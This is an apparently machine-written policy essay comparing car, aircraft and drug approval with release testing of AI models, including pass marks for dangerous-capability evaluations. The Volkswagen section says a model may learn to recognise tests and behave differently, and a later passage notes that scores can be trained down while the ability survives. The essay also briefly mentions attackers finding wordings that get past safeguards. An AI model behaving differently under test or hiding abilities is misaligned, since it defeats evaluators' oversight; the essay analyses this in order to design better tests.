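Before a company can sell a new car in the European Union, a government authority must certify that the design meets written technical requirements, a process called type approval. The authority relies on tests of a representative vehicle by laboratories it has chosen. Aviation regulators also certify designs before sale, but they rely on analysis for the worst failures, which are too rare to measure in test flights. Both systems have failed badly, in the cases of Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX, and both failures have close parallels in AI testing.

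### Type approval, step by step

Approval starts with the requirements a vehicle must meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and trailers, refers to a long list of separate acts on subjects such as braking and exhaust emissions. Many of these acts set numerical requirements. For example, a new diesel car may emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory test.

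The manufacturer applies to one authority in one member state and submits a folder of drawings, data and descriptions that identify the type. It must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, and after a refusal it cannot apply again in another country. These rules prevent a manufacturer from trying one authority after another until it finds a lenient one.

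The manufacturer then supplies specimens, and technical services (laboratories the authority has designated) test them. Where the rules give a range for a test condition, the laboratory may pick any value within it, so the manufacturer can't tune the vehicle to a single known setting. The authority and the laboratory also have a right to see any software and algorithms they consider necessary.

If the specimen passes, the authority issues a certificate, and other member states must normally let the vehicle be sold. The one exception is that the authority must refuse to certify a vehicle that meets every requirement if it finds that the vehicle still presents a serious risk to safety. It must then send its reasons and evidence to the other member states. The EU thus keeps a broad judgment, similar to "no unreasonable risk", as a backstop to the specific tests.

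Conformity of production means checking that the copies sold match the approved specimen. The authority examines the manufacturer's arrangements for this before it grants approval. Afterwards it checks samples at the factory at least once every three years, unless the specific rules set another frequency, and chooses any variable test conditions at random. Separate market surveillance authorities test vehicles already on sale, and must run at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles must run at least 70 tests. This is a small sample, but manufacturers don't know which vehicles the authorities will pick.

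The manufacturer must also report any change to the details in the approval file. The authority then decides whether to revise the file without new tests, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only the developer decides before release whether a model counts as "substantially modified".

Vehicle safety in the United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and no agency has to approve the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall. As under SB 53, the company vouches for itself. But the government writes the vehicle standards, and most of them include a limit and a published test procedure, so the agency can show that a company's declaration was wrong. For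 exhaust emissions, however, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it sells a car.

### Why driving software needed more than a track test

A brake test on one dry road is a good guide to braking on another, because the same physics applies. Driving software behaves less regularly, so a test in one situation is a weaker guide to how it will behave in others. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A track test would have caught this only if the testers had thought to include such a pedestrian, and they would have needed to think of every other case the designers had missed too.

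Driving more miles doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and the software would have changed many times by then.

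The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. The forum's first rule for a system that takes over the driving was *UN Regulation No 157* (UNECE, 2021). It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods while the driver stays ready to take over. The original version allowed this only in passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

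Part of the regulation works like traditional type approval. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front (16.67 metres per second × 1.6 seconds). The manufacturer declares how far ahead the sensors can detect other road users, which must be at least 46 metres, and a technical service verifies the figure. But the regulation also prohibits the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and no finite set of track tests could establish that the system meets this requirement.

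The regulation therefore adds an audit. The manufacturer has to show how it identified hazards, chose test scenarios and set its acceptance criteria. It must also show that the system will be no riskier than manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority checks the argument for selected hazards and verifies that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. It also tests selected functions on a track, observes the car in real traffic and simulates a fault in at least one component. The manufacturer can keep its most confidential analysis on its premises but must open it to inspection.

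The auditors need to know two engineering standards. The first covers parts that fail, and the second covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system misreads its surroundings. AI evaluators mostly need the skills behind the second, because a model that answers a dangerous request is usually working normally.

Regulators started with a narrow use and widened it two years later. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. The amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022).

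In June 2026 the same forum adopted rules for systems that do all the driving, at least under defined conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and with an audited safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling hazards. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that each vehicle must record safety-relevant data for regulators to examine.

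The rules exist in two versions. One is a binding regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose parties accept each other's approvals. The other is a template that each country may adopt or ignore, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. The binding version was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice lists it as draft Regulation 185 and gives countries six months to object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

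This approach covers far more of what can go wrong on a road than a track test does, but it is less precise. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The standard of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, without presuming any one method to be better, so two authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same car. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning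 rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators do have a number, and their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours comes from rough historical arithmetic. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure. The allowance for each is therefore

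(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion flight hours through test flights, because a test programme lasts only a few thousand hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, and a billion hours without a failure would still be weak evidence that the rate is that low.

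Engineers break an aircraft down into parts whose failure rates they can measure. They list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing, and rate each outcome by severity. For a catastrophic outcome, they work backwards to find the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plane becomes uncontrollable only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

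The safety case for backup systems depends mostly on the assumption that they fail independently. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Certification rules therefore also require engineers to look for single events that could disable several backups at once.

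A worn valve may fail at random, but a programming error produces the same fault every time the same conditions arise, so engineers don't assign software a failure rate. Instead, they control how people write and check the code. For the most critical software, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, run tests that exercise each decision in the code, and have someone independent review the work. This method doesn't transfer to a frontier model because training sets billions of weights that nobody wrote to meet a particular requirement, and a reviewer can't trace requirements to them.

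### Volkswagen and the predictable test

European laboratories used to test a car's emissions by running it on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. The results were repeatable, which made comparisons between cars fair, but they increasingly differed from emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. Manufacturers could create much of the gap without illegal software, by exploiting tolerances in the test and fitting technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic.

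In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in normal traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most driving, so diesel emission controls could evidently work outside a laboratory.

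The Volkswagens' engine software recognised the test from signals such as speed, air pressure, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. California's regulator questioned the company for more than a year and rejected its explanations, and a recall in late 2014 did not solve the problem. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

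Type approval had failed because the car's software could detect when it was being tested. Checking production cars against the approved type would not have helped, since they all ran the same software. American and European law already prohibited such "defeat devices". A measurement in conditions the software had not been written to recognise exposed it, and the manufacturer admitted to it because regulators could withhold the next approval.

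The EU had known about the gap and had been working on a road test since 2011. New types of car have had to pass one since September 2017. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment attached. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU later cut this to 1.43 times. The EU set the allowance partly to account for measurement error and partly as a concession to manufacturers, but even this looser limit was more useful than a stricter one that cars met only in the laboratory.

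Legislators also rewrote the approval rules. In the preamble to the 2018 regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, they conceded that recent problems had revealed "particular weaknesses" in the system. The European Commission can now test cars itself, but it cannot use the laboratory that did the original approval test. Manufacturers must disclose the settings needed to repeat a test, including to qualified outsiders. The regulation also prohibits them from designing vehicles that perform differently in tests and break the rules in normal use.

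Products that behave differently during testing are a harder problem for AI evaluators. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, so investigators could find it and a court could punish the people responsible, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A release condition that copied the EU's ban on *designing* a product to behave differently during testing would miss that case. A better condition would limit the difference itself, for instance by setting a maximum gap between a model's failure rates on recognisable tests and on tasks that closely resemble real use.

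### The 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved an updated version, the 737 MAX, by amending the existing certificate. The new plane's larger engines sat further forward and changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used the reading from a single sensor to push the nose down in that situation.

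On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered the software until the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off the same system on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The protection an aircraft system needs depends on how severe its failure would be. No single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure, but a "major" failure, which mainly adds to the crew's workload, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight-hours. Before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, activated when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this failure as major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

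Little evidence supported the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the nose but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, that fault also made the control column shake and set off several warnings about speed and altitude. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

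During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speed and move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time, instead of the original 0.6. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the change.

Delegation was part of the reason. The FAA can appoint a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Still, the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself, and flying became much safer over the decades in which it delegated this work. The FAA's more specific mistake was that it let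 Boeing judge the assumption on which the safety rating depended, then missed a change that made the assumption more important.

Conformity of production also failed. The approved design included an alert for when the plane's two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the delivered aircraft because the software had linked it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and put off the fix until a later update.

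Evidence that the Boeing 737 MAX was unsafe came from fatal crashes in service, and the FAA was slow to act on it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued a reminder of the emergency procedure and let the planes fly while Boeing revised the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, with simulator training for pilots and software that compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors.

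Safety arguments for AI often contain an assumption like Boeing's. A developer may argue that a model's dangerous conversations will do little harm because staff will review each alert within an hour. An assessor should test whether staff can do this on a night shift with a realistic number of alerts, most of them false. If the developer later gives the model new tools, someone outside the company should check whether an hour is still fast enough.

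### What carries over to AI models

Several practices from vehicle and aircraft approval could be applied to AI models without a breakthrough in AI research. Approving a fixed specimen suits AI models well because copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas cars from the same factory differ slightly. A hash can confirm that the weights match, but not that the tools and classifiers around them do. Repeatable tests can also be used, along with several rules that make them harder to game: the authority chooses the laboratory, the laboratory varies the settings, and a company that fails cannot switch to another assessor.

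Limits on use carry over to AI models only in part. UN Regulation 157 could begin with slow motorway traffic because a car can detect what kind of road it is on and refuse to drive itself elsewhere. A competent human driver is a usable comparison because driving is one task that millions of people do every day. A frontier model has no similar boundary on its use, and no single human occupation is a standard for everything it does. A developer can create a boundary by releasing a model as a hosted service for one purpose, such as answering questions about tax forms, and blocking all other uses. An authority could then approve that service much as it approves a lane-keeping system, but the approval would not cover the general model underneath.

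A deeper difference is that people who want an AI model's help with a weapon will search for requests that get past its safeguards. Vehicle and aircraft rules do cover sabotage and cyberattack, but their failure rates describe faults and traffic that arise without anyone looking for the worst case. Suppose a model's training and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, one request in a million would get past both. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets past both can keep using it and post it online for others.

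## How medicines are approved on evidence gathered before sale

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed experiments on patients and accepted that the drug is safe and effective. Testing a drug resembles testing an AI model because nobody can work out from a molecule's structure everything it will do in a human body, so the company has to try it and see. Researchers have since checked the evidence behind many approvals and found that some kinds held up poorly.

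### What the company has to show

In 1938, the year after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. In 1962, it added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness. The two are hard to separate because a drug is considered safe if its risk is acceptable given its benefit. The FDA may therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects it would not accept in a cold remedy.

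Evidence of effectiveness has to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), their purpose is to separate a drug's effect from other influences. Some patients would recover without the drug, some feel better because they have taken a pill, and doctors who hope for an improvement tend to see one. Researchers therefore usually compare the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing medicine, assign patients to each at random, and hide from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment.

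The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) also calls for a protocol, a written plan that states the trial's objectives and methods of analysis. In practice, the company names a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial has succeeded, before it sees any results. Suppose it instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and reported the best one. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An AI developer that runs 20 evaluations and decides afterwards which ones count can pick out a lucky result in the same way.

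For decades the FDA normally wanted two such trials. Half of the chance results would favour the drug, so a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the norm, and draft guidance followed in June. The law has allowed this since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. The confirmatory evidence can be a second trial, but it can also be animal studies or an account of how the drug works. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

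A company must also register a new drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so the agency knows about a trial before the results are in. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, count this among the conditions that make drug approval workable. No American law gives officials the same advance knowledge of AI tests. A developer could run an evaluation ten times with different prompts and report only one run, and an official who saw only the final report might never learn about the other nine.

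### What each phase of testing can detect

After animal tests, a drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 often uses healthy volunteers, while the later phases use patients with the disease. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, gives the usual trial sizes as fewer than 100 people in phase 1, up to several hundred in phase 2 and up to 3,000 in phase 3.

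A trial's size limits how rare a side effect it can detect. If a side effect occurs in a fraction *p* of the people who take a drug, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% when *p* is about 3/*n*, the same rule used in the earlier example of 3,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. The table applies this rule to trials of typical size.

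| Phase | People taking the drug | Usual length | Main purpose | Rarest side effect with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | 1 in 27 |
| 2 | 300 | Up to two years | Look for benefit and common side effects | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,500, with 1,500 more on placebo | One to four years | Weigh benefit against harm | 1 in 500 |

A side effect that appears once in a trial may not be recognized, because a single case of liver failure among 1,500 patients could be a coincidence. Detection is even harder when the drug causes something common. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises that to 1.5%. In the phase 3 trial in the table, there would be about 15 heart attacks on placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so a trial this large would usually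 fail to detect that the drug increased heart attacks by half.

Most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). A six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrols.

### Measurements that stand in for health

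A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters directly to the patient, such as living longer, having fewer strokes or being able to climb stairs. These outcomes can take years to observe, so companies often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that is supposed to predict them. Cancer trials may measure tumour shrinkage instead of survival, and diabetes trials may measure blood sugar instead of complications. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved on surrogates.

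A surrogate can correlate with the outcome in patients even if changing the surrogate doesn't change the outcome. Ice on the windscreen predicts road accidents, but scraping it off doesn't remove the ice on the road. Similarly, a drug can improve a measurement without affecting the cause of the disease, or while doing harm in another way.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Write *Z* for the treatment a patient gets, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the outcome that matters. The surrogate has to meet the condition

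P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect if researchers who know the surrogate result learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient got. Hardly any surrogates meet this condition, so researchers usually settle for a weaker test. They collect many trials, measure how much each treatment changed the surrogate and the outcome, and see how closely the two sets of changes match. Blood pressure does fairly well as a surrogate for stroke across several kinds of drug. Common cancer surrogates do worse. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes their link with survival and quality of life as weak to moderate.

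### The heartbeat drugs that raised deaths

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s it seemed obvious that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and drugs that suppressed them were already on sale. The FDA approved one, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives the entry rules: patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to keep taking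 an active drug or switch to a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.

After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Most of the extra deaths came from the irregular rhythms that the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued testing a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

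The researchers had chosen people whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so every patient in the comparison had already passed the surrogate test. Fainting and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for them would have seen nothing unusual. A doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths in that time with the drugs and two without, and the extra deaths would not have stood out among people known to be at risk. Researchers needed a placebo group and some 1,500 patients to show that the treatment was killing people.

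CAST shows how badly a good explanation of how a drug works can mislead people. The FDA's new policy lets a company support its single trial with such an explanation, and in 1986 the explanation in favour of these drugs would have seemed excellent. CAST does not show that flecainide is harmful for every patient, however. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

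### Approval first, proof later

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Naci and colleagues report that cancer drugs received more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020, and that the supporting trials were often small and had no control group.

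Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Inside Precision Medicine's *Most Cancer Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval Do Not Improve Survival* reports that nine of those 29 had shown neither benefit. Of the other 17 approvals, it reports that ten had been withdrawn and seven were still awaiting a decision.

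Some of the other 57% may still work, because some trials were unfinished and longer follow-up could reveal a benefit, though it seldom does. In *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025) studied 77 confirmatory trials behind conversions to regular approval. Twenty-five showed longer survival at the time of conversion, and only seven more did over roughly the next five years.

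Follow-up trials also run late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that of 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed their trial deadlines. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials tend to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs, and advises patients and doctors to treat delay as a warning.

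The case for accelerated approval is that delay also causes deaths. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. The additional cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. Whether this was worth the money is debatable, but patients would have lost those years if the regulator had insisted on full proof.

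### What comes to light after approval, and what the FDA can do

New risks often emerge once a drug is on sale. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a serious safety event (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017). The 123 events consisted of 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals.

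Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had some safety action after approval, typically about two years later. This share is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes drugs that only had ordinary additions to their label's warnings, which the earlier study did not count. Under the earlier definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify, though over a shorter period. Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common where the required follow-up trial included a safety analysis (12 of 13 drugs, against 24 of the other 39). One likely reason is that people find more harm when they look for it, so a drug may have few known problems because few people have looked for them.

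The FDA can order further studies, change a drug's label or withdraw its approval, but these powers have worked slowly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Withdrawal can take even longer when a company resists. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until April 2023.

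In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still has a strong reason to cooperate. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, according to an FDA spokesperson quoted in Medical Xpress' *Many cancer drugs still unproven 5 years after accelerated approval* (2024).

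### Would drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. A company that expects to bring out more products therefore has a lasting reason to test carefully and keep the regulator's trust. They doubt that approval regulation would work for frontier AI yet.

Part of their objection is that AI models keep changing after release. A molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. With an AI model, a regulator would have to decide whether each altered version was similar enough for the old evidence to apply.

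Carpenter and Ezell put more weight on uncertainty. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and know how to look for it, how often it occurs and what it leads to. Assessors of frontier AI may be able to list a harm without being able to give its probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because people design tests around the scenarios they can imagine.

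Harm from AI can also spread in ways that harm from a drug usually doesn't. A drug mostly injures the people who take it, and one that fails its trials goes unused. But someone could steal the weights of a model that failed its evaluation and use them to harm people who never used it. A developer in a country with weaker rules could expose everyone else to the same danger, so one country's veto over a release would offer only partial protection.

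Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act only after sale, and it took more than half a century to reach the present system. They suggest that AI regulation could develop similarly, starting with registration, reporting and incident records, and using the findings to standardise tests. They concede that the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned enough to prevent them, and might be hard to recover from. The FDA gained its power to review drugs before sale only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and waiting for a disaster to prompt reform would be unacceptable if that disaster were an engineered pandemic.

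The Ada Lovelace Institute sees the same uncertainty as a reason to require approval sooner. In a study based on interviews with 20 experts, it judges frontier models to be at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommends an approval gate before release, which a developer couldn't pass without satisfying a regulator. The institute argues that a gate works best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which would give them a reason to explain their technology to officials. The institute also admits that drug-style approval is expensive, which favours large companies, and that the FDA relies on industry for expertise. About a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest in the five years before the study.

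The two positions overlap, since the Ada Lovelace Institute would also begin with lighter requirements and fix thresholds only once regulators had agreed on tests. They differ over the period before then, when the institute would still make developers prove safety to a regulator. That requirement is weak, as it would be in any law, because nobody has settled what counts as proof. But a regulator could already apply a narrower condition for release. It could approve the test plan in advance, require the developer to register every run, and refuse release if the developer departed from the plan. This would stop the developer from choosing its evidence after seeing the results, though it would not establish whether the model was safe.

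The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a summary of a discussion among experts, says the FDA's approach applies best to particular applications of AI. The FDA likewise approves a drug for a stated use. The institute also wants developers to provide evidence of benefit as well as safety. Such evidence would matter under the FRONTIER Act, which would weigh a model's "anticipated benefits" against catastrophic risk without requiring anything like a trial to show that the benefits are real.

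### Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. When a release condition relies on a benchmark of virology or hacking skill, the score is a surrogate endpoint, standing in for how much more damage people would do with the model than without it. Hardly anyone has validated such a score against real harm. Carpenter and Ezell name "the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk" as perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval.

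To validate test scores as a surrogate for harm, researchers would use the same method as in medicine, comparing many models to see whether differences in their scores matched differences in the harm they caused. There are almost no catastrophes to count. Fraud and routine cyberattacks are common enough to study, but criminals don't report which model they used, and no one assigns models to the public at random. Researchers can partly address this with a controlled experiment in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model and some without. The result would still be a surrogate, but a much closer one than an exam score.

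Without that work, a score could be misleadingly high or low. A model that does very well on written virology questions might be little use to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive, while one that does poorly might still be very good at working out why an experiment failed.

Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, but CAST showed that the prediction failed once doctors suppressed them with drugs. A benchmark score may likewise be a fair guide to danger until a developer trains the model to lower it. If the developer teaches the model to refuse virology questions or suppresses the knowledge behind them, the score will fall, but the ability may survive, as it often does after machine unlearning. An assessor should therefore ask whether a model with a low score never had the ability or was trained to score low.

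A drafter can still use a benchmark that no one has validated, as the FDA does with surrogates that are only reasonably likely to predict benefit. The drafter should then name in the condition the harm that the score stands for, state that the link is an assumption, and specify who must test it and by when. The FDA's experience with late trials suggests that this test should already be under way when the model is released.

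## Checking whether a model is below a capability threshold

To release a model without extra safeguards, a developer may have to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Because testers can't observe the lack of an ability directly, they give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, try to get its best performance, and check whether the result is far enough below a level fixed in advance. The conclusion depends on the tasks they choose, the margin they leave and, to a surprising extent, how they set the model up.

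### From a feared harm to a pass mark

A drafter should start with the harm and work towards the test. The steps below use an invented example of a regulator worried about attacks on hospitals.

1. Name the harm and the actor. Criminals shut down a hospital's network and demand a ransom. They are a small gang who can program but have nobody able to break into well-defended systems.
2. State the ability that would matter. The model can take the gang from a stolen staff password to control of the whole network, without an expert's help.
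3. Choose tasks that testers can score. They build 200 exercises on simulated hospital networks, each with a clear end point, such as opening a file that only an administrator can read.
4. Set the pass mark and the safety margin. Security specialists judge that a model able to solve half the exercises could replace the missing expert, so the threshold is 50%. The developer has to show that the model is below it even after an allowance for ability the testers failed to bring out.
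5. Elicit. The testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and use a version that doesn't refuse.
6. Test on exercises the developer has never seen, and keep a record of every run.
7. Report the score with its uncertainty, along with the hours, tools and attempts behind it.

Drafters who start from an existing benchmark, rather than from the harm they want to prevent, can end up precisely measuring something that has little to do with that harm.

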